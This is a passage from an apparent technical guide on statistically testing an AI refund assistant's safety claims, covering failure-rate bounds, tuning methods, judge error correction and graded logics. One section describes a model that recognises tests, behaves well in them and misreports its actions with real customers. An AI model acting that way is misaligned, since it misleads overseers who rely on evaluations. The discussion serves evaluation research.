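| 2 | 628 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 clean sessions, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 sessions, hoping not to see a second. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% can then pass with no failures in 299 sessions or with one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### One set of sessions or three

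The shop could run a separate set of sessions for each part, or score every session for all three failures. The second option needs 299 clean sessions instead of 897. The intersection-union test is still valid with shared sessions because it does not require the three tests to be independent.

Shared sessions also show which failures occur together. Suppose that 500 sessions contain one disclosure, one unauthorised refund and one misreport. Each part has one failure, an upper bound of 0.95% and a passing result, so the test supports the shop's claim, which sets three separate limits. Support for the manager's stronger claim, that at least 99% of sessions are free of every failure, depends on whether the failures happened in the same session. If they did, only one session in 500 was bad, and the upper bound on the rate of sessions with any failure is also 0.95%, which supports the claim. If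 they happened in three different sessions, that bound is 1.54%, and the test does not support the claim.

When the rule is zero failures, both claims need the same evidence, which is 299 sessions without any disclosure, refund error or misreport. If each type of failure has a true rate of 0.1%, the probability of 299 such sessions is 0.74 if the three types always occur in the same session and about 0.41 if they never do.

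Separate sets can also support the manager's claim, but they require more sessions. Adding three separate bounds of 1% gives a combined bound of only 3%. A joint calculation gives a tighter bound, because an assistant whose three rates add up to 1% would be unlikely to get through all the sets without a failure. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 300 clean sessions in each set, 900 in total. The sets must all come from the same distribution. If the testers look for disclosures among order enquiries and for unauthorised refunds among complaints, the rates describe different kinds of session, and their sum means little.

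### Choosing a setting after seeing the results

So far we have assumed that the assistant stays the same after testing, but in practice the shop might use the test results to adjust it. Suppose the assistant hands a customer over to a human whenever its estimated probability that a refund request is genuine falls below some threshold. The testers try 20 thresholds on the same recorded sessions, working out where each would have triggered a handover, and the shop picks one that meets all three limits.

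A single test at 5% no longer protects the shop, because each unsafe threshold adds another chance that one will pass by luck. If the 20 results were independent and every threshold were unsafe, at least one would pass with probability 0.64. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022; first version 2021) solves this problem for any predictive model. The method of the same name computes a p-value for each setting and returns a list of settings. The user picks δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every setting on the list meets the limit, so the user may choose any of them.

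Testers can build the list with the Bonferroni correction. With 20 thresholds and δ = 5%, each threshold has to pass its test at the 0.25% level, which takes 597 sessions without a failure. Fixed-sequence testing is usually better. The testers rank the thresholds in advance from most to least cautious, test each in that order at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the ranking passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

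When there are several limits, Angelopoulos and colleagues take the largest p-value within each setting, as in the intersection-union test. The three parts need no correction for multiple testing because a setting must satisfy all of them. The shop may pick any of the 20 settings, so that choice does need a correction.

The researchers tested the method on images and medical-expenditure data. In one experiment, an image classifier had to meet two limits. It could reject at most 5% of ordinary images as foreign to its task, and its sets of candidate labels could miss the right label at most 1% of the time. The researchers set δ to 10%, used 8,000 images to choose settings and 2,000 to check them, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. One version of the method broke a limit in 10% of the splits, the share that δ permits. A later experiment imposed three limits on a system that finds,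 outlines and names objects in photographs. These results confirm the statistics, but none of the tasks involved an agent or a harmful output.

The order of testing matters a lot when there are many settings. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the data into two halves. They use the first half to find the settings that no other setting beats on every measure, and rank these by their largest p-value. They use the second half to run the tests. They applied this method to language models that skip some computation to save time, with limits on the loss of accuracy. The halves must stay separate because a ranking based on the test data would favour settings that happened to do well on it.

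The settings can also be instructions to a language model. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) describes an organisation that combines five system prompts with five example conversations and wants to know which of the 25 combinations keep toxic replies within a limit. The paper uses Learn then Test for limits on average scores and other bounds for limits on the worst replies. The shop could screen the assistant's instructions this way and then choose the most helpful version that passes.

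If a system's error rate is above the target, it must decline to answer some minimum share of the time, and no statistical method for tuning it can remove that limit. Kotte (2026) computes this minimum in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* Suppose the assistant would pay unauthorised refunds in 5% of all sessions, and the shop wants that rate to be at most 1% among the sessions the assistant keeps. Even if every session it hands over would have gone wrong, the assistant must hand over at least (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%, of all sessions. With a less accurate threshold, it would have to hand over more.

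*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for setting thresholds in systems with several filters in a fixed order. Each filter scores an answer, and the first score above its threshold triggers a response, such as a refusal. Each filter also has a limit on the average loss from the responses it triggers. The method sets the thresholds one after another, using the filters' priority order to avoid searching all combinations.

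Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to questions from a public safety dataset. The first filter scored violent crime, weapons and self-harm, the second scored non-violent crime, defamation and breaches of privacy, and the third measured the model's uncertainty. They set the thresholds on 500 examples and checked them on another 500. Averaged over ten random splits, all three risks were close to their limits. Three versions of Learn then Test did worse on the remaining goal of not passing on unhelpful answers. However, these versions used the Bonferroni correction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues had found fixed-sequence testing much more powerful.

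The guarantee is also weaker than that of Learn then Test, because it holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data. A method that produced a loss of 0.5% half the time and 1.5% the other half would meet an average limit of 1%, but exceed that limit in half of its uses.

More importantly for safety claims, each budget in the experiment limits the unhelpfulness of the refusals that a filter causes, not harm. A filter that lets everything through causes no refusals, so it meets any budget. MultiRisk chooses the strictest filters that the budgets allow, but its guarantee does not limit how many harmful answers get past them. The shop could use MultiRisk to cap the cost of turning customers away, but it would still have to count unauthorised refunds separately.

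### How far a clean record can shift a belief

An upper bound rules out high failure rates at a chosen error risk. A reviewer may want to know something else, namely how much more credible a clean record makes it that the system is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p, or that it is some fraction r of p. If n independent trials are all clean, the odds of the higher rate against the lower one change by the factor

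Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

A test result shifts the odds between two failure rates by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and lower values favour the lower rate. The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. The only way to get stronger evidence from a record with no failures is to run more trials or use trials that separate the two rates better.

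If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure double the odds of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, even 520 prompts without a failure only multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, because a clean record is likely under both rates. A reviewer who began with even odds would lower their credence in the higher rate from 0.50 to 0.44.

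The required factor depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards deploying an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator therefore needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%. Even 100,000 prompts cannot produce a twofold shift for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, so counting failures on fixed prompts cannot support the safety claim for catastrophes that rare.

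Kaur applied these calculations to eight public evaluation suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for a limit of 0.1%. An unsafe model with a failure rate of 0.1% would have a 0.59 probability of no failures on AdvBench (520 prompts) and a 0.12 probability on the largest suite (2,100 prompts). Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If their failure rates are 0.5% and 1%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,700 prompts per model, which is more than any of the suites has.

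The audit used the size of each suite but assumed the failure rates, so it does not rank the suites by quality. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to measure whether a model refuses too often, while another suite consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges that the suites belong in one comparison only because developers cite them all to support deployment.

Kaur concludes that, at a failure rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, a clean record is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single observed failure. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure, like a clean record, favours a rate below 1%. The comparison does not mean that a clean record could outweigh a failure that counts against the model.

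Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial than fixed prompts. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, the same drop would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a rate of 0.1%. The team's success rates here are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them, for instance by letting the team attack a model known to be unsafe. Even if its success rate is high, a team that breaks into safe and unsafe models equally often gives no evidence when it fails.

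Kaur's ratios apply to one part at a time, and the credence that all the parts hold can be much lower than the credence in each. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that each of the refund assistant's three rates is at its lower value. A tenfold shift in those odds raises each credence to 10/11, or 0.91, but by the conjunction bounds, the credence that all three rates are at their lower values may be as low as 0.73. After a twofold shift, each credence is 2/3, and the lower bound for all three is 0. The intersection-union test avoids this loss because it only limits how often the shop makes a false claim and does not measure how credible the claim has become.

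### Drawing trials from a stated distribution

All of these results apply to the distribution the trials came from, so the testers have to specify it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. The tester describes possible situations as a graph, in which points stand for things such as questions or objects and lines connect those that belong together. The program draws random pieces of the graph, turns each into a prompt, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the results.

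In a test of long conversations, each point in the graph might be a harmful question, with lines connecting questions on related topics. A random path through the graph gives a sequence of questions, and the whole conversation counts as one trial. The shop could build a similar graph of orders, complaints and forged receipts. The program draws each path independently, so the trials meet the main assumption of the binomial bound. A reviewer can also see exactly which situations the trials cover.

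Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to show that two models were unsafe. Qwen-VL, which processes images as well as text, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in scenes of a car turning right in the rain. Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. These results prove that the failures exist, even if the test distribution is unrealistic. A clean result on the same prompts would be harder to use, because a shop using the model would still have to argue that its customers' prompts resemble the test prompts.

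That argument can fail without any change to the assistant. Suppose it pays unauthorised refunds in 0.2% of sessions with honest customers and in 20% of sessions with fraudsters. If fraudsters make up 1% of the traffic, the overall rate is about 0.4%, well within the limit. If their share rises to 5%, the overall rate is about 1.2%. An upper bound from the earlier traffic was correct for that traffic, but it no longer applies to the shop's current traffic.

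Kotte measured the effect of such shifts on open language models that extract information or answer questions. The system withheld answers when its confidence was below a threshold, which was set on one dataset and tested on another. In 14 of 16 transfers to datasets where the models' ordinary error rate exceeded the target, the error rate among the answers it gave also exceeded the target. Adjusting the threshold as new results came in did not solve the problem. A stricter monitor, which received feedback on whether each answer was right, including the withheld ones, certified nothing in any of the 16 cases and so made no false certifications.

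Benchmarks can also differ from real use in less obvious ways. Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real conversations. Prompts within a benchmark resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

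### Trials that are not independent

Suppose the shop's testers write 30 scripts and reword each one ten times to get 300 sessions. If all versions of a script always end the same way, the testers have effectively run only 30 trials. If no session fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. If the versions only tend to end alike, the bound is between 1% and 9.5%.

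A common rule of thumb divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per script and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 sessions carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting this reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is exact only for a whole number of independent trials. Testers should use a model that includes the correlation, or draw more scripts and fewer versions of each.

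Kaur gives a practical example from Anthropic's report on the language model Claude 2. The developers counted 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, which would give a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But they sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, from the published count.

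The same problem affects tests by skilled attackers. When an expert makes 100 attempts and learns from each one, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repeat would need another operator to start fresh, with no shared notes.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model that recognises tests can make any failure count misleading. Suppose the assistant misreports its actions in 1% of real sessions but never when it detects a test. If it always detects the test, its record will always be clean, whether the testers run 299 sessions or 299,000. The upper bound on its failure rate is correct for tests, but the separate assumption that it behaves the same way with customers is false.

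More trials of the same kind cannot reveal this, because the model's single policy of behaving well in tests determines all their results. The testers need different evidence, such as records from real use or sessions the model cannot tell apart from real use. They can also check their methods on a reference model with a known fault. But Kaur points out that if the reference model shows its fault openly while the target hides its own, the testers will overestimate how much evidence a clean record from the target provides.

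## Scores and grades

A failure count records only whether each session failed. A refund that is one pound too high and a leaked list of a thousand customers would each count as one failure. Testers who want to tell such cases apart ask the judge for a grade. Whether they can average or multiply the grades depends on what the numbers mean.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Suppose the judge rates the worst thing the assistant does in each session from 1 (harmless) to 10 (disastrous). The ratings rank the sessions by severity, but they don't show that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, or that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. Statisticians call this kind of scale ordinal because it gives only the order.

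According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that with such numbers we should use only statistics that stay the same when we switch between equally legitimate numberings. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate for measuring length. On an ordinal scale, any renumbering that keeps the order is legitimate.

When severity levels are ordinal, comparing their averages can give different results depending on how the levels are numbered. Suppose version A of the assistant gets severities of 4, 4 and 4 in three sessions, and version B gets 1, 1 and 9. The averages are 4 and 3.7, so B looks safer. If the testers had labelled the ninth level 20 instead of 9, B's average would be 7.3 and A would look safer, even though the sessions were the same. Multiplying an ordinal likelihood by an ordinal severity, as many risk matrices do, has the same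 problem.

The median passes the test because it comes from the middle session under any numbering. It is 4 for A and 1 for B, and B's near-disaster has no effect on it. For a safety claim, the share of sessions at or above a fixed level is usually more useful. The share at or above level 7 is zero for A and one in three for B, and renumbering the levels would not change either share.

Velleman and Wilkinson dispute Stevens's rule in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They object that people who use his scale types to guide data analysis ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of later work. Their objection is reasonable when the numbers mean more than an order. If the shop defines severity as the cost in pounds, for example, the average severity is an average cost, which is meaningful. Without such a definition, a ranking by averages depends partly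 on an arbitrary choice of labels.

Language models now produce ordinal scores in bulk, and leaderboards routinely average them. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, warn that this distorts results in a way that more data cannot fix. They recommend a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. In it, the log-odds that an output gets score k rather than k − 1 are

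θ − δ − α − τk,

where θ is the ability of the tested system, δ the difficulty of the prompt, α the severity of the judge and τk the difficulty of the step up to score k. The data determine each τk, so the steps need not be equal, and a strict judge no longer makes a system look worse than a lenient one would.

Katoch and colleagues fitted an extended version of the model, which also uses direct comparisons between answers, to a public benchmark judged by GPT-4. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.80, so they ordered about one in ten pairs of systems differently. The model gives each system a single ability, which Katoch and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The shop would need a separate ability for each part of its claim, because politeness could otherwise make up for leaks.

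Rasch models can also show that a scale is faulty. If the step up to 3 is harder than the step up to 4, there is no output for which 3 is the most likely score, so the scale in effect lacks that level. Merging neighbouring levels often fixes this. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found such disordered steps in language models' ratings of, for example, how insulting a text was. The language models still agreed closely with one another on most of the properties they rated, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that a scale works.

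### Three ways to compute "and"

Suppose the judge grades each session from 0 to 1 for confidentiality, correct payment and honest reporting, with 1 the best. Fuzzy logic combines such grades into a grade for the conjunction with functions called t-norms. The order and grouping of the grades don't affect the result, raising one grade never lowers it, and combining a grade with 1 leaves that grade unchanged.

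The three versions of "and" mentioned earlier (the minimum, the product and max(0, a + b − 1)) are all t-norms. The last is named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, and for n grades it becomes max(0, a1 + … + an − (n − 1)). The table compares them with the average, which is not a t-norm.

| Grades | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
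| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for safety. The assistant kept its data private and paid correctly, but reported its actions very badly. All three t-norms give the compound claim 0.2, while the average gives it 0.73, which obscures the bad reporting. With a t-norm, the result is never higher than the lowest score. Joining a with 1 gives a, and lowering the 1 to b cannot raise the result, so "a and b" is at most a, and by the same argument at most b. The average also breaks the classical rule for "and", because it gives a true claim joined with a false one 0.5 instead of 0.

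The minimum gives a session the grade of its weakest part. Łukasiewicz's function adds up the parts' shortfalls, which suits parts that draw on a shared error budget. The product reduces the session's grade by a proportion for each part. The minimum works on an ordinal scale because it only compares grades, but a 0.6 for confidentiality must then mean something comparable to a 0.6 for honesty. The other two functions do arithmetic on the grades, which an ordinal scale does not support.

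The same formulas, when applied to probabilities, give a share of sessions that testers can check by counting. A combined grade follows from a definition that someone chose, so counting sessions cannot confirm or refute it.

### Which classical laws survive

Each way of computing "and" violates some law of classical logic. In the table below, "not x" is 1 − x, and each "or" is derived from its "and" by De Morgan's law, which gives the maximum, x + y − xy, and min(1, x + y), respectively.

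| Classical law | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and A" equals A | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| "A and not A" is always 0 | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)" | Kept | Lost | Lost |

Without the first law, repeating a rule in a checklist can lower the score. If the confidentiality rule has a grade of 0.9 and appears twice, the combined grade is 0.81 under the product and 0.8 under Łukasiewicz's function. With ten near-copies, the grade would fall to 0.35 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz's function. The minimum stays at 0.9 in both cases. Under the first two functions, a developer can therefore lower an assistant's score by listing the same requirement in more detail, or raise it by merging requirements, without changing the assistant.

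Without the distributive law, two reviewers can write the same claim in classically equivalent ways, as "A and (B or C)" or as "(A and B) or (A and C)", and get different grades. If A, B and C are each graded 0.5, the product gives 0.375 for the first form and 0.4375 for the second, and Łukasiewicz's function gives 0.5 and 0.

Under the minimum, a half-true claim joined with its negation by "and" gets 0.5 rather than 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs the minimum and the product with a different "not", which turns 0 into 1 and every other grade into 0. This restores the second law, but double negation fails because "not not A" turns a grade of 0.3 into 1.

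Graded reasoning can still be valid. Each t-norm has a matching conditional, "if A then B", whose grade is the highest number whose conjunction with A's grade does not exceed B's grade. For Łukasiewicz's t-norm, this is min(1, 1 − a + b), where a and b are the grades of A and B. B's grade is therefore at least the grade of the conjunction of A with "if A then B". For example, if the parts of a safety claim have a joint grade of 0.9, and the claim that they imply the whole has a grade of 0.8, then the whole has a grade of at least 0.8 under the minimum, 0.72 under the product and 0.7 under Łukasiewicz's t-norm.

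### Margins with a sign

Some properties are measured on a natural scale, such as pounds, seconds or metres. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, grades these properties by a signed margin called robustness. For example, a rule might require that throughout a session the total refunded stays below £40 and each reply takes less than 30 seconds. If the total peaks at £38 and the slowest reply takes 21 seconds, the margins are £2 and 9 seconds.

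The score for "and" is the smaller of the two margins, the score for "or" is the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "At all times" takes the smallest margin over time, and "at some time" takes the largest. In this example, the whole rule scores 2. A positive score means that the session followed the rule, a negative score means that it broke the rule, and a score of exactly 0 doesn't show which. If the assistant had refunded £43, the score would be −3, no matter how fast it replied.

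Changing the units can change the size of the result but not its sign. With money measured in pence, the first session's margins are 200 and 9, so the rule gives 9 instead of 2, and the reply time determines the result.

Differences in scale between margins cause trouble for engineers who use margins to search for failures. Their programs vary the inputs of a simulated system step by step, always towards a lower margin, to try to push it below zero. When one margin runs into the thousands and another into the tens, one can mask the other. The field already knew of this difficulty when Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) named it the "scale problem" in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*.

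They tested this on a simulated car that had to keep its road speed below a limit and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute. For one such rule, an established search tool called Breach found a violation in 15 of 30 trials. When they kept the same car and rule but changed the unit of speed to make its numbers a hundred times smaller, Breach found a violation in all 30 trials. With numbers ten times larger, it found none.

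This happened because the minimum keeps only the smaller margin. When the speed numbers were small, the search worked on speed, where a violation existed, but when they were large, it worked on the engine limit, which the simulated car could not break. Putting both quantities on a similar scale therefore does not solve the problem, since the factor of ten did that and made the search fail.

To address this, Zhang and colleagues search for a violation of each part separately. A bandit algorithm uses the rewards from earlier attempts to choose which part to try next. The reward is the fraction by which the search has reduced that part's margin so far, so the units cancel. This method succeeded in 27 to 29 of the 30 trials, whichever unit was used. On a hard rule about a fuel mixture, however, it found a violation in 5 trials, while Breach found one in 6.

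The algorithm can safely search for a failure of each part of a conjunction separately, because one failed part makes the whole conjunction false. A disjunction is false only when both parts fail at the same moment, so the algorithm measures one part only at moments when the other has already failed. Testers who attack an AI system can divide their search in the same way. If they find no failures, though, they cannot compute an upper bound on the failure rate, because a directed search does not draw its trials at random from ordinary traffic.

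*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) applies the logic to planners built on learned generative models, and describes robustness as how much noise can be added to a signal before the verdict changes. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the logic as a natural fit for robots and other physical systems, but treats the safety of language-model agents as a matter of probability because their behavior varies randomly. A margin describes one run, and another run of the same prompt may have a different margin. The shop could compute each session's margin and count the negative ones, but the result would again be a count of failures. Even that is difficult for disclosures, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a reply is from containing someone's address.

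In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) use margins to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. They build a confidence curve by averaging the probabilities the model gave to its own words within each reasoning step. A program then looks for temporal formulas that separate the curves of right answers from those of wrong ones. The formulas for wrong answers were similar across tasks, while those for right answers varied more. The method converts each margin ρ into a confidence between 0 and 1 by applying an S-shaped function to αρ + β, with α and β learned from data.

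Mao and colleagues report better-calibrated confidence than with earlier methods. But the conversion loses the link between the margin's sign and the verdict, since a margin of 0 becomes a confidence of 0.5 only if β is 0. The result also estimates how likely an answer is to be right, not whether a run followed a rule.

### Pass marks before or after combining

A safety claim needs a verdict, so the testers have to compare grades with a pass mark. They can compare each part's grade and then join the verdicts with the classical "and", or combine the grades first and compare the result.

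When grades are combined by taking the minimum and all parts share one pass mark, it makes no difference whether the mark is applied before or after combining, because the smallest grade reaches the mark exactly when all of them do. The order matters with the product. At a mark of 0.8, three grades of 0.9 each pass, but their product, 0.729, fails. No t-norm exceeds the minimum, so if a grade combined with a t-norm reaches the mark, every part does too. Combining first is therefore sound, but it can reject claims whose parts all pass. An average can reach the mark even when a part fails. At a mark of 0.7, grades of 1, 1 and 0.2 pass on average, although 0.2 is far below the mark.

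If the parts have different pass marks, the testers can subtract each part's pass mark from its grade and take the smallest difference, provided they use only the sign of the result.

Combining grades across sessions is riskier. Suppose confidentiality gets 1 in the first session and 0.2 in the second, while honesty gets 0.2 and then 1. Each part averages 0.6 and passes at a mark of 0.5, even though one part fails in each session. To find out how often sessions go wrong, testers should therefore decide whether each session passes, then count the failures. They can then use the confidence bounds for failure rates, provided they fixed the pass mark before looking at the results. They should still keep the grades, because a verdict alone does not distinguish a narrow failure from a severe one.

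### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Real judges miss some failures and flag some clean sessions, which we have ignored so far. A judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a session containing a failure, and its specificity, c, is the probability that it does not flag a clean session. Lowering the threshold at which a grade counts as a failure usually raises one and lowers the other.

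If r is the true failure rate, flags come from two sources, real failures and false alarms:

flag rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (flag rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 and flags 2% of sessions. The true failure rate is then 0.01/0.79, or about 1.27%. In 10,000 sessions there are about 127 failures, and the judge flags 101 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,873 clean sessions, so almost half of its 200 flags are false alarms. With this judge, the flag rate is higher than the true rate when the true rate is below 4.8%, and lower when the true rate is above 4.8%.

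The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, developed in 1978 for diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use it to estimate the rate of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" is what the shop calls specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates and adds the condition that the judge does better than random guessing.

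The shop has to estimate s and c from calibration sessions that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty. In the shop's terms, with n test sessions, f calibration sessions with a failure and g clean ones, and with p for the flag rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + r² s(1 − s)/f + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/g] / (s + c − 1)².

With n = 10,000, f = 200 and g = 500, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 2.4%, or from 0 to 2.3% with the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend. About 90% of the variance comes from the 500 clean calibration sessions. Running more test sessions would hardly help, since the shop mainly needs a more precise estimate of its judge's false-alarm rate.

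The shop doesn't need the specificity if it only wants an upper limit on the failure rate. False alarms only add flags, so the sensitivity s times the failure rate r is at most the flag rate, and r is at most the flag rate divided by s. If the judge flags none of 500 sessions, the upper bound on the flag rate is 0.60%. With a known sensitivity of 0.8, the failure rate is then at most 0.75%, which meets the 1% limit. If the sensitivity is itself an estimate, the shop needs a lower bound for it and has to split the permitted 5% error between the two bounds. It also needs a separate sensitivity for each part of the claim, because a judge that is good at spotting leaked addresses may be poor at spotting false reports.

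### When the correction fails

The denominator s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, measures how well a judge separates failures from clean sessions. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. When J is small, the correction magnifies every error in the data. Fiedler (2026) studies this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, along with the related problem of calibrating a judge on one model and reusing the result for another.

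Suppose the shop calibrates its judge on the old assistant, and a new version makes subtler mistakes that the judge catches only 40% of the time. If the new version fails in 2% of sessions, the judge flags 1.78% of sessions. Applying the old calibration to that figure gives an estimated failure rate of 0.99%, which is just inside the limit but about half the true rate.

Fiedler found the same kind of error in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a public benchmark, and a third, Mistral Large, judged the answers. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with a confidence interval that included 0. One comparison with shared calibration confidently favoured the wrong model. PPI++, an alternative estimator that uses human labels for each model under test, performed better in Fiedler's simulations.

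Lee and colleagues showed that one calibration can be used for different test sets as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's case breaks this condition, as would a judge that favours certain models. Katoch and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 favours models from its own provider, but they give no confidence interval for the effect.

The correction can't be applied to a judge that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed agent, similar to the refund assistant, that takes food and drink orders. The company's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. If sensitivity is 0 and there are no false alarms, the correction formula becomes 0/0, and every failure rate fits the data equally well.

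Yet the judge had detected many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and it filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the only categories on its scoring sheet were intent, brand voice and personalisation. The gate used none of these scores and responded only to crashes and hard-coded checks. The result of zero flags therefore reflects the company's whole testing process more than the language model's ability to detect defects, and a better model would not have changed it.

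### Adding a judge to a deterministic check

When a program can check a rule exactly, the shop does not have to rely on a judge alone. For example, a program could compare every proposed refund with the order record. This deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input, but the verdict can still be wrong if, say, the record contains a forged receipt. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves what happens when a refund needs approval from both the check and a judge.

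The false acceptance rate is the share of bad refunds that get through, and the false rejection rate is the share of good refunds that do not. Fix a set of proposed refunds, each of them good or bad. Then:

1. A bad refund gets through the combination only if both the check and the judge accept it.
2. So every bad refund that gets through the combination would also have got through the check alone.
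3. The number of bad refunds is the same in both cases, so the false acceptance rate cannot rise.
4. Every good refund that the check rejects, the combination rejects too, and the judge may reject others. The false rejection rate therefore cannot fall, and it may rise.

The proof assumes nothing about the judge, which may be inaccurate, biased or under an attacker's control. If a customer gets the judge to approve a bad refund, the refund still has to pass the check. Replacing "and" with "or" reverses both inequalities, and the same customer could then use the judge to bypass the check.

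Suppose the check accepts 5% of bad refunds and rejects 1% of good ones, while the judge accepts 20% and rejects 3%. By the conjunction bounds, the combination accepts between 0% and 5% of bad refunds and rejects between 3% and 4% of good ones.

The theorem does not imply that accepted refunds are more often correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed refunds are bad. The check alone accepts 5 bad refunds and 891 good ones, so 0.6% of accepted refunds are bad. Adding a judge that approves every bad refund and rejects half of the good ones still lets the 5 bad refunds through and raises their share to 1.1%. If the assistant keeps proposing new refunds until one is accepted, that refund is more likely to be bad with this judge than without it.

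The check's own false acceptance rate also depends on which defects the testers try. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured it on documents and programs that they had damaged on purpose. After they used this collection to repair their checks, none of 209 damaged items passed. When they damaged the items in new ways without changing the checks, 23.3% passed.

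## Undecided and contradictory verdicts

Even a careful judge sometimes cannot label a session. The log may be broken, judges may disagree or abstain, the session may stop before the refund assistant reports what it did, or the run may be invalid because the assistant found the test's answer key. A comparison can also lack support, as when a new version of the assistant hands every customer with a gift card to a human, leaving testers no gift-card sessions in which to compare it with the old version.

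Counting undecided results as passes makes the assistant look safer than the evidence shows, and counting them as failures can reject a safe assistant. Dropping them can cause either error. Some logics avoid the choice by treating "undecided" as a separate outcome.

### Kleene's three values

Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic, which dates from 1938, adds the value "unknown" to true and false. The order of A and B makes no difference in this table:

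| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

The negation of an unknown claim is also unknown. A compound claim has a definite value only when its known parts are enough to determine it. For example, a claim might be that a particular session contains no disclosure, no unauthorised refund and no misreport. If the testers find a disclosure, the claim is false, even if they never recover the payment log. If they rule out a disclosure and a misreport but can't check for an unauthorised refund because the payment log is missing, the claim is unknown.

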